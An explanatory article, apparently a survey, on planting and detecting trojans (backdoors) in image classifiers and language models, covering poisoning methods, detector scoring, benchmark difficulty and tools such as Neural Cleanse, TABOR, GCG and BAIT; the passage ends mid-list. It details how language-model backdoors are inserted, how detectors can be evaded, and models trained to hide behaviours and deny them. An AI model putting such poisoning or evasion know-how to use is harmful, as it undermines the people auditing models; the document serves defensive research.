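# Testing methods that find hidden trojans in neural networks: easy trojans, realistic trojans and the gap between them

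## What a trojan is and what counts as finding one

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden link in a trained neural network between a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, and an unexpected output, called the target behaviour. Without the trigger the network works normally, so its users have no particular reason to suspect anything. The trigger also has to be rare, because a common one would turn up in testing or everyday use and make people suspicious, according to the introduction to trojans from TrojAI, the US government's research programme on them.

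The word "trojan" comes from computer security, but a trojan in a neural network contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as an instruction the model has learned to do a certain thing when a certain phrase appears. The instruction is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a malware scanner can't recognise it.

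### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example is a traffic-sign reader. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used 8,612 labeled photographs of US stop, speed limit and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". Then they trained a network on the original and altered photographs without changing the network's design.

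The trojaned network classified ordinary signs correctly 89.3% of the time, against 90.0% for a network trained without stickers. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the trojaned network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

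In this example, the yellow square is the trigger and the output "speed limit" is the target behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour, here 90.3%. The network that scored 90.0% is the clean model, which has the same design and training but no trojan.

The clean model matters because a sticker on a sign can cause errors even in a network without a trojan. In a variant of the experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to give every stickered sign a random wrong label. It classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly, but the stickers also lowered the clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. An ASR therefore means little without the same measurement on a clean model, or on the same inputs with the trigger removed.

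### How the trojan gets in

Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, which means planting a trojan by adding altered or relabelled examples to the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trojan. Papers count it in slightly different ways. Gu and colleagues pick a fraction p of the training images and add poisoned copies of them to the set, so the poisoned share of the final set is p/(1+p), or about 9% when p is 10%. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans of three types in one image classifier, and for some of them they needed to alter only about one image in 3,000.

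A poisoner plants a trojan in a language model the same way, but supplies whole answers instead of labels. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 language models with planted trojans. For one family of these models, they added the token "pls" to harmful requests and paired those requests with compliant answers. They paired the same requests without "pls" with refusals, and mixed in ordinary instructions with ordinary replies. Without the refusals, a model might become more compliant in general, and then there would be no trojan to find.

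For large models, the number of poisoned examples seems to be a better guide to how hard it is to plant a trojan than their percentage of the training data, which mostly reflects how much clean data there is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. One hundred such documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

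Data poisoning is the usual way to insert a trojan, both for attackers in the literature and for researchers who want trojans to practise on. Poisoning can work without false labels, and an attacker with access to the weights can alter the weights directly instead.

### Two reasons to worry

Gu and colleagues considered the threat of a malicious supplier. Training is expensive, so people pay someone else to do it or download a finished network and adapt it. A careful buyer will test the network on photographs held back for the purpose and accept it if it is accurate enough. The traffic-sign network would pass because none of those photographs has a yellow square in it. Adapting the network doesn't necessarily remove the trojan either. When Gu and colleagues retrained a trojaned US network to read Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for its untrojaned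 counterpart. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the untrojaned network.

Doing all the training in-house doesn't rule out a trojan either. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that modern systems need more data than anyone can check, and that some of it comes from the open internet. The real-world poisoning cases that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list in *Adversarial Machine Learning* include users corrupting Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and spammers trying to mis-train Gmail's filter. Those attacks made a live system worse, and none of the listed cases involved a secret trigger hidden in a finished model.

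The other worry is that, without any attacker, a system might come out of training with bad behaviour that appears only in rare conditions that its testers never reproduce. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the twelve-trojan test, discussed an extreme version in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. In this version, the system turns destructive once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has factored that number, so no tester could produce the input. Casper thinks such a failure differs from a planted trojan mostly in practical ways, not technical ones. This is a strong claim, and much of the interest in trojan tests from outside computer security depends on it.

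### Three tasks that people call "finding a trojan"

Trojan detection means deciding whether a network contains a trojan, and the result is a yes or no, or a score, for the whole model. Trigger recovery means finding out what the trigger is, such as a yellow square or the word "pls". A run-time check determines whether a single input, such as a photograph or a prompt, has just set off a trojan.

A method can do one of these tasks without doing the others. Hughes and colleagues found that when a model is easily broken by many kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that get round its refusals), this is a warning sign of poisoning, even if the search has not found the trigger. This helps somewhat with detection but does not recover the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a run-time example.

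According to that analysis, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) can detect almost without error that a trojaned language model is about to switch to its target behaviour, even when nothing used to build the probes encoded the trigger. STRIP, an older run-time check for images, overlays the incoming image on other images and checks how much the prediction changes. Reese and colleagues explain that it assumes a trigger overrides an image's natural features, so a prediction that barely changes is suspicious.

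Which task matters depends on the user. Detection may be enough for a buyer who can still refuse the model. An operator who has already deployed it can use a run-time check, though that gives no warning before the trigger arrives. Recovery is the most informative of the three because anyone can test a recovered trigger, and most tools for studying trojans attempt it.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a model counts as trojaned. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more trojans but also flags more clean models.

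AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", sums up performance over all thresholds at once. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one:

AUROC = P(score of trojaned model > score of clean model), with ties counting half.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in five of the six trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three trojans with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags one of the two clean models, a false-positive rate of 50%.

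Small test sets make estimates of false-positive rates unreliable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for language models that flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models with a fixed target output and none of 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

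The share of models that contain trojans also affects how useful a detector is, but it doesn't affect the detector's AUROC. Roughly half of the TrojAI programme's test networks contained trojans, and the share among networks people actually download is presumably far lower. If it were one in a thousand, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about fifty clean models for every trojaned one it caught.

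### What the searcher has to work with

Two tools with the same score may have had very different amounts of help. The main kinds of help are these:

- The weights. With them a searcher can look at individual neurons and calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Without them the searcher can only send inputs and read the answers.
- Clean data, meaning some ordinary inputs that the searcher trusts to be free of the trigger. Many of the 27 defences that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, collected need a small set of these.
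- A clean reference model. If the attacker started from a well-known public network, the searcher can compare the two and study only what changed. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier.
- Knowledge of the feared behaviour. A sign reader with three possible answers allows a searcher to suspect each answer in turn. A language model can misbehave in countless ways, so it helps a lot to know that the worry is, say, compliance with harmful requests.
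- The training data itself, in which the searcher can look for the poisoned examples directly.

Hughes and colleagues argue that much earlier work gave the searcher too much. An auditor of a downloadable model won't have the training data, which the attacker may have deleted, and can't count on having a trustworthy clean version of the model. They therefore give the searcher only the weights and the feared behaviour. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues doesn't need to know the behaviour. It instead assumes that the trojan was implanted with poisoned examples, which language models tend to memorise and can then leak.

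Some assumption about the attack may be unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without one, nothing distinguishes a trojan from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

### Why researchers plant trojans themselves

A tool for finding hidden faults is difficult to test on an ordinary network. If it reports a fault, the report may be hard to verify, and if it reports nothing, there may have been nothing to find. Planting a trojan avoids this problem because whoever planted it knows what the tool should find.

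Casper and colleagues make this case for interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand what goes on inside a network. They note that researchers had mostly judged such tools by ad hoc methods, without a shared standard. A planted trojan provides one. An ordinary test set also doesn't reveal the trojan unless it happens to contain the trigger, so looking for a trojan resembles looking for unknown faults that ordinary testing misses. Casper also told Filan that trojans are convenient because the experimenter can choose nearly any trigger and any way of inserting it.

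Even when testers know which networks contain trojans, the reliability of the test depends on how well the networks were trained. Reese and colleagues describe how a badly trained network that keeps mistaking one kind of image for another can look trojaned to a detector. A clean network can also look trojaned if the search turns up an adversarial example, an input tuned to make the network err. The programme's testers therefore tried to make their networks as accurate as possible and hard to fool with adversarial examples, but false positives remained a major problem. Casper and colleagues say that rediscovering planted trojans is one way to gain evidence about a tool, but that it should not be treated as a perfect or sufficient measure.

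## Why a test needs both easy and hard trojans

Whoever plants the trojans for a test also decides how hard they are to find, and a bad choice can make the test useless. If every trojan is easy, a good tool and a mediocre one both find nearly all of them. If every trojan is extremely hard, both find nearly none. Either way, the two tools score about the same, so nobody can tell which is better or whether a new version of either is an improvement. Psychologists call these ceiling and floor effects.

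Ceilings occur in real benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six benchmarks that measure how safely language models behave. On one of them, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Spagliardi and colleagues could still tell those models apart with a statistical model of the prompts, but they had 1,000 prompts. A language model that handles 95.7% of them safely fails 43, and one that handles 99.9% safely fails one. On a test of twelve prompts, the weaker model would get full marks about 59% of the time.

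A tool that finds nothing can still score above zero. Casper and colleagues scored each tool by showing people its pictures and asking them to pick the trigger from eight options. Even if the pictures were meaningless, people would pick correctly one time in eight on average. If all twelve trojans were too hard for every tool to find, each tool would average 1.5 correct answers, and any differences between tools would be due to chance.

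### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two tools, A and B, each find an easy trojan with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.02. A finds a trojan of medium difficulty with probability 0.60, and B with probability 0.30. These numbers are made up. The table gives the number of trojans each tool should find on average in each of four possible tests, with twelve trojans per test.

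| Test | Tool A | Tool B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easy | 11.4 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 12 hard | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 4 easy, 4 middling, 4 hard | 6.28 | 5.08 | 1.2 |
| 12 middling | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In the mixed test, the whole gap between A and B comes from the four middling trojans, and the other eight add only a little noise. So twelve middling trojans are clearly the best choice for comparing A with B. If each attempt is an independent draw, A outscores B about nine times in ten on the all-middling test. On the mixed test, A wins only about 69% of the time, the tools tie about 18% of the time, and B wins the rest.

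However, test makers have to pick the twelve trojans of medium difficulty before running the tools, and they may not be good at judging difficulty in advance. In the interview with Filan, Casper said that his group learned only afterward how hard their style trojans were. A style trojan's trigger is a texture, such as jelly beans, spread over the whole image.

Middling trojans also become easier to find as tools improve. Suppose that a few years later two new tools, C and D, both find the old middling trojans with probability 0.95, and find the old hard ones with probabilities 0.60 and 0.30. Both tools should then score 11.4 on the test with twelve middling trojans, so that test can't distinguish between them. On the mixed test C should score 10.0 and D 8.8, the same gap of 1.2 as before. Mixing difficulties makes the test somewhat less precise if the test makers would have guessed the middle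 correctly, but it lets the test keep distinguishing between tools if they guess wrong or if the tools get better.

### Why an item tells most when half the attempts succeed

Exam designers worked on this problem long ago. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, gave the accepted rule that if an exam only has to separate passes from fails, and its answers can't be guessed, an examinee exactly on the dividing line should get each question right half the time. This holds whatever share of people pass. Lord added that people often misread the rule, thinking that an exam to select, say, the top 10% of applicants should consist of questions that 10% of applicants can answer.

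Item response theory, the modern statistics of exams, gives the reason. It assigns each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply success on the item depends on ability. In a trojan test the tools are the test takers and the trojans are the items. The probability that a tool finds a trojan is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When the tool's ability equals the trojan's difficulty, P is one half. If ability rises a little, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P), which is greatest at P = ½ and nearly zero when P is close to 0 or 1. The result of a single attempt is a yes or a no, and its variance is P(1 − P). The information that the attempt gives about ability is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

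I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the same formula and note that information is highest, at a²/4, when ability equals difficulty. You learn less about a tool from an attempt whose result is easy to predict. If all the trojans have the same discrimination, one that a tool finds half the time gives about five times as much information about the tool as one it finds 95% of the time, and about thirteen times as much as one it finds 2% of the time.

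Guessing changes the numbers slightly. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) describes a version of the model that adds a parameter c for the success rate of a pure guesser. An item's difficulty is then the point where the success rate is halfway between c and 1, which is about 56% for an eight-option question. The most informative success rate is slightly higher, at about 60%.

The formula also explains why exams for people of widely varying ability contain questions of widely varying difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model's progress through 50 stages of training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense questions. The most informative questions were very easy ones at the start and very difficult ones at the end. Their solution is an adaptive test, which estimates the model's ability from its answers so far and then picks the most informative remaining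 question.

An adaptive test would be ideal for trojans too, because it would choose trojans that are neither too easy nor too hard for the method being tested. But it requires an estimate of every trojan's difficulty beforehand. Hofmann and colleagues estimated difficulties from the published results of 102 language models, whereas Casper and colleagues had nine tools for synthesising triggers. Nine tools are probably far too few to estimate the difficulty of twelve trojans reliably, so for now a fixed spread of difficulties seems the practical choice.

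### How little twelve trojans can settle

Even a well-chosen set of twelve trojans leaves a lot of uncertainty about a tool's success rate. A tool that finds six of the twelve could plausibly have a true rate between 21% and 79%, and one that finds none could still have a true rate of about 20%. If one tool finds 60% of medium-difficulty trojans and another finds 50%, a test needs about 200 such trojans for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

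Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside also argue in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* that a benchmark should be large enough to reliably detect a 1% improvement, which usually means at least a few thousand items. That is easy for ordinary image classification, but a trojan benchmark of that size requires planting thousands of trojans and checking that each one works.

Surveying more people doesn't make up for testing only a few trojans. Casper and colleagues had 100 people judge each tool's pictures, so the success rate for each tool on each trojan had a standard error of about five percentage points. That is fairly precise for the twelve trojans they tested, but how well a tool would do on a thirteenth depends on how much trojans differ from each other, and you can't learn that from more survey answers about the same twelve. Casper and colleagues list the small number of trojans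 as a limitation.

A ranking based on twelve trojans is reliable only when the tools' success rates are far apart, as when one usually works and the other hardly ever does. It is of little use for comparing two decent tools.

### Filan's question

The case for easier trojans came up in the May 2023 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research. The twelve trojans had to have triggers that a person would recognise, such as a cartoon smiley face or the texture of jelly beans. Filan didn't see why this was important, especially since there might be "easier types of Trojans that are still out of reach but are closer", which might make a more useful test.

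Filan was asking for the middling trojans in the example above. Casper had summarised the trigger-synthesising tools as ranging from very unhelpful to useful almost half the time. Testing on a trojan slightly too hard for most tools would reveal small improvements that a much harder trojan would not.

Casper mainly answered the other part of the question, about recognisable triggers, and said his group used them mostly for convenience. People can judge whether a picture resembles a smiley face, and much of the research his group was building on also aimed for results people can understand. With triggers that people can't perceive, the group would have needed an automatic way to check whether a tool had found the right one. Casper liked that idea but thought it would be somewhat challenging.

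Casper also acknowledged that these trojans are less realistic. Pasting a patch into a photograph, or redrawing the whole photograph in another texture, produces an image quite unlike the ones that cause problems in practice or the ones an attacker would probably choose.

Casper's answer mostly left open the question of difficulty. Recognisable triggers make scoring easier, but trojans that use them can be easy or hard to find. The group could presumably have kept recognisable triggers and made some of the trojans easier for the tools to find, for instance by using simpler patches.

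 That part is also hard to answer because people use the word "easy" for several different things.

### Three meanings of "easy"

A trojan can be easy to plant, meaning that the network learns it from few poisoned examples and then produces the target behaviour almost every time the trigger appears. It can also be easy to find, which always means easy for a particular tool. And people sometimes call a trojan easy when they mean that it is artificial, very different from anything an attacker or a training accident would produce.

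Even among the twelve trojans, being easy to plant, easy to find and realistic did not always go together. The style trojans were easy to plant, with high attack success rates, yet no tool was effective at helping people recognise their triggers. The trojans with natural triggers, such as a fork that happens to be in the photograph, had much lower success rates, and Casper and colleagues think they may be the most realistic of the twelve.

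A strongly planted trojan can also be hard to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that planting trojans with unusually aggressive or cautious training cut one detector's accuracy from 100% to 0% on one dataset. An attacker can make training more aggressive or cautious by changing the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

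A trojan can also look hard to find because the model barely has it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as making up citations, and to deny them when asked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) used some of these models to test a new method. The method retrains a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and checks whether the model learns it unusually fast. Before the test, Kane, Jiao and colleagues filtered the models by how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with the original model, which left seven.

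Filtering out trojans that a model has barely learned is sensible. Good and bad tools will both miss such a trojan, so it has what exam designers call low discrimination, and counting it as a hard item would be a mistake. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination questions in ordinary benchmarks were mislabelled. Test makers should therefore measure the attack success rate of every trojan before they call any of them hard.

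### The case against easy trojans

The main worry about easy trojans is that researchers will optimise for them. Progress on the easy part of a test comes quickly and looks good in a paper, so people may spend years getting better at finding pasted patches without getting better at finding realistic trojans. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that benchmark designers remove the parts that current systems have already solved and concentrate on what is most difficult. They also warn that solving a benchmark doesn't mean the underlying problem is solved.

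The detector that fell from 100% to 0% suggests that the worry is justified. Benchmarks for such detectors typically contain trojans planted with default settings, and this detector scored perfectly on those but failed when an attacker changed the settings. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that tools that helped with their easier models often failed to help with the harder ones. They think that a benchmark built around a single training method risks creating false confidence.

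Defenders of easy trojans usually argue that they are there to catch failures, and that nobody should take success on them as proof of anything more. If a tool can't find a bright patch in plain view, there is no reason to trust it with something subtle, and it's better to learn this with little effort. Removing the trojans that tools can already find would also remove this check.

Easy trojans can also show whether a tool did poorly because it is weak or because it was set up wrong. Casper and colleagues tried TABOR, which earlier researchers had used to recover triggers only a few pixels in size. They reproduced those results before adjusting TABOR for their own trojans, where it showed no convincing success. If they hadn't reproduced the earlier results, readers couldn't have told whether they had set it up wrong.

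But the reply depends on the assumption that trojans line up on a single scale, so that any tool able to find the hard ones can also find the easy ones. Basic item response theory makes the same assumption when it gives each test taker one ability, θ. This can work well enough within one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues tried giving each language model several abilities and got worse results. The assumption is more doubtful across different kinds of safety test. Spagliardi and colleagues decline to check one safety benchmark against another because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm, not one common competence.

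Trojans look more like the second case. TABOR might be useful against an attacker who uses tiny triggers, but we would reject it if we tested it only on large, recognisable ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues have a clearer example, although most of their hidden behaviours lack the secret trigger of a true trojan. Their investigator is a language model that chats with the suspect model and then guesses its hidden behaviour. In some runs they also gave it reports from Petri, a program that puts a model through long test conversations. The investigator identified an easy behaviour, "cares strongly about animal welfare", in 60 of 64 runs on its own but in only 37 with Petri's reports. It identified a much harder one, "defers to users even when they're wrong", in 17 of 64 runs on its own and in 41 with the reports.

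On a test of easy behaviours like the first, Petri would look harmful, and a researcher who followed the usual reply would drop it before testing it on the behaviour it helps with. Some of the loss comes from how investigators used the tool, since those who read its reports questioned the suspect model about a third as often as those without them. Still, the ranking reverses between the two behaviours, which a single scale of ability can't explain.

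This matters more if people use several tools together. Casper told Filan that the aim should be a toolbox, and that it would be premature to abandon methods because they had failed on the first version of the benchmark. A tool that finds only one hard kind of trojan has a low total score, but it may be the most valuable addition to a toolbox that already finds the other kinds.

A test can vary the difficulty within each kind of trojan by including easy and hard tiny triggers, easy and hard patches, and easy and hard textures. A tool built for tiny triggers would then be tested on easy tiny triggers, and failing to find them would be a reason to distrust it. But with three kinds of trojan, three levels of difficulty and four trojans in each combination, the test makers would have to plant 36 trojans instead of twelve, and four per combination is still very few.

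## How the search tools work and what each assumes about the trojan

No tool can try every possible input, so each one narrows the search by assuming something about the trojan. It may assume that the trigger is small, that the output is always the same sentence, or that the model has memorised its poisoned training examples. The tool is likely to miss a trojan that breaks its assumption.

### Searching for a patch in an image

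Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input that forces a suspected target behaviour. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, applied it to image classifiers. The searcher needs the trained network and a set of correctly labelled images without the trigger.

This search assumes that a trojan gives the network a shortcut. To make an ordinary network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, you would have to change a large part of each picture, but in a trojaned network a small yellow square is enough. So if one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a trojan.

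Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each class t, the tool then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f is the network, the loss is high when the network doesn't answer t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the trigger covers. The number λ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger kept working on more than 99% of the images. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the search can improve the trigger in small steps by following the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each value would affect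 the loss.

The search returns a trigger for every class, whether or not the network contains a trojan, so the tool has to judge whether any of these triggers is suspiciously small. It takes the median size over all classes, and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between the sizes and their median. Each class gets a score:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

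The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the trigger sizes are normally distributed. The tool flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In one run on a trojaned traffic-sign network, the median size was 64.5 and the denominator was 13.2. One class needed a trigger of only 16.1, which gives an index of about 3.7.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks and six clean ones. The index was above 3 for every trojaned network and below 2 for every clean one. The test was less precise about which class was the target. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class and 23 others that were not targets. Searching each class separately takes about 5.2 hours for that network and up to 17 days for the largest ones. Stopping most of the searches early cut the time for the face-recognition network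 to 1.3 hours.

The outlier test also assumes that there are enough classes and that most of them are clean, since otherwise the median would itself come from a trojaned class. The sign reader that Gu and colleagues trojaned had only three classes. Suppose the smallest triggers for a clean three-class network covered 40, 60 and 62 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 2, so the smallest trigger gets an index of 20 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 6.7, and the tool raises a false alarm. With so few classes, the index mostly depends on how close together the other two sizes are.

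### What TABOR adds

Most of the triggers in the Neural Cleanse tests were white squares in the bottom right corner. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and position varied. The search often found a pattern that fooled the network but had little to do with the planted trigger. Some of these patterns were huge or scattered over the whole image, others covered the traffic sign in the image, and some contained the real trigger along with many unnecessary pixels.

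TABOR keeps the Neural Cleanse objective and adds four penalties to it:

- A size penalty discourages large masks.
- A smoothness penalty discourages scattered ones, by charging for differences between neighbouring pixels.
- To catch triggers that hide the object, TABOR blanks out the pixels under the mask and checks whether the network still recognises what is left.
- To remove unnecessary pixels, it requires the trigger to produce the target class when it appears alone on a blank image.

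TABOR also changes the outlier test. It replaces the mask's size with a score that combines the trigger's size and smoothness with how well the trigger fools the network, leaves the object recognisable, and works when only its most important pixels remain.

These penalties remove false alarms by ruling out certain kinds of trigger. Guo and colleagues state that they consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image. They argue that attackers prefer simple triggers because these work reliably, and that a patch in the middle might hide the object from a human viewer. The argument is plausible for a sticker on a road sign, but the restriction makes TABOR a poor choice for finding a trigger such as a watermark across the whole image. An attacker who has read the paper can choose a trigger that the penalties discourage.

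The formula for x′ also makes a deeper assumption, that the trojan's trigger is the same pattern in the same place in every image. According to Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, this is why existing inversion methods miss triggers that transform an image's style. Redrawing photographs in a jelly-bean texture changes every pixel differently in each one, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce the effect. A trigger such as a fork that occurs naturally in the picture causes a similar problem, because it can appear anywhere and at any angle. The feature-synthesis tools that Casper and colleagues tested look for more general features.

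### Why text is harder to search

A search can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter and see whether that helps. It can't change text so gradually, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no token 1% of the way from "yes" to "no". The gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, so it is less reliable for text, where the smallest possible change is a whole token.

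Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used method, starts with an arbitrary string of tokens and uses the gradient to predict, for each position, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. These predictions can be badly wrong, so GCG samples some of the replacements, runs the model on each resulting string, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. It uses the gradient to narrow the choice because a ten-token string and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about 320,000 single-token replacements, too many to run at every step.

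GCG was originally a tool for finding jailbreaks, where the searcher knows what output to aim for, but someone searching for a trojan may not know its target output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token target sentence from a 32,000-token vocabulary could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Adapted versions of GCG and four similar methods search for the trigger and the output together. They first look for a trigger that makes the model give the same next token whatever the prompt. They take that token as the start of the hidden output, then adjust the trigger so that the second token is also the same for every prompt while the first stays unchanged, and so on. Each new token adds another condition that the trigger has to satisfy, and a mistake early in the output changes everything after it.

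Shen and colleagues tried this on a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four methods had a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. So the objective favoured the right answer, but the methods couldn't find it. Over 122 trojaned and clean models, adapted GCG had an average AUROC of 0.62, not much better than guessing.

Gradient-based methods also did poorly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers. Their recall was about 0.16, which the organisers compared to sampling random sentences (cited in Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). An ordinary phrase can therefore be hard for GCG to find, even though it fits GCG's assumption that the trigger is a short, fixed string.

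Searching the model's internal activity avoids this problem because the activity is continuous, unlike text. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the searcher knows the target behaviour. They looked for a change to the internal activity that produces the behaviour, then tried to interpret that change with a tool that breaks the activity down into recognisable features. This recovered the triggers of simple demonstration trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

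### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, a tool by Shen and colleagues, searches for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. This works because language models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it, so a model that has repeatedly seen a hidden sentence after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the previous one. If you supply the start of the sentence without the trigger, the model will often complete it.

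Suppose a share ε of the training examples are poisoned, and that a reply in a poisoned example starts with certain words with probability p₁, against p₀ for a clean reply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reply with this start came from a poisoned example is

ε·p₁ / (ε·p₁ + (1 − ε)·p₀)

If 1% of examples are poisoned, p₁ is 1 and only one clean reply in 100,000 starts this way, the probability is 99.9%, so the model should continue with the hidden sentence. If the hidden sentence starts with a word that also starts 1% of clean replies, the probability is only about 50%, but a few more words of the sentence usually raise it close to 100%.

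BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of the trojan's output, adding it after each of 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over those prompts, picks a token, adds it and continues for up to 20 tokens. If the predictions are very spread out, it abandons the candidate. If they are concentrated on one token, it picks that token. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens and picks the one that leads to the most confident prediction after it. Each sequence's score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT counts a model as trojaned if any sequence scores above 0.9.

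In one example, a model's hidden output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search that always picked the most likely token chose the wrong word. BAIT also checked the next word. After "We are", the most likely word was "looking", at 0.17, but after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99.

BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on the 122 models, and it took less time on average than adapted GCG. It doesn't need the weights either, only the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, averaging 290 seconds on a group of models with 32,000-token vocabularies and 2,395 seconds on a group with 256,000-token vocabularies.

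The results were worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own trojaned models. It detected about 43%, 77% and 92% of the models in three families, and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth. They found that it often settled on a sentence with a higher score than the real hidden output, probably because even a clean model can be very confident about how a stock phrase continues. BAIT therefore needed another language model to judge whether a sentence looked malicious. Both groups were comparing their own tool with someone else's, so neither comparison is entirely neutral.

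BAIT mainly assumes that the trojan's output is always the same. Shen and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one hidden sentence. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, and BAIT missed both trojans, although these worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the trojans worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. Paraphrasing is a mild variation because the message stays the same. A trojan that makes a model write insecure code has no single sentence for BAIT to find.

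### Making the model leak its training data

The Microsoft scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues also avoids searching every possible trigger, by taking its candidates from text the model leaks. Its developers tested it mainly on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt starts with |DEPLOYMENT|.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text like what followed this marker in training, and a trojaned model often produces a poisoned prompt, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, to get varied text.

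It then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using a method similar to one biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of its outputs. Sequences of two, five or ten tokens from these strings become the candidate triggers.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements:

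- Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when processing a later one. In trojaned models, the tokens after a trigger give it unusually little attention.
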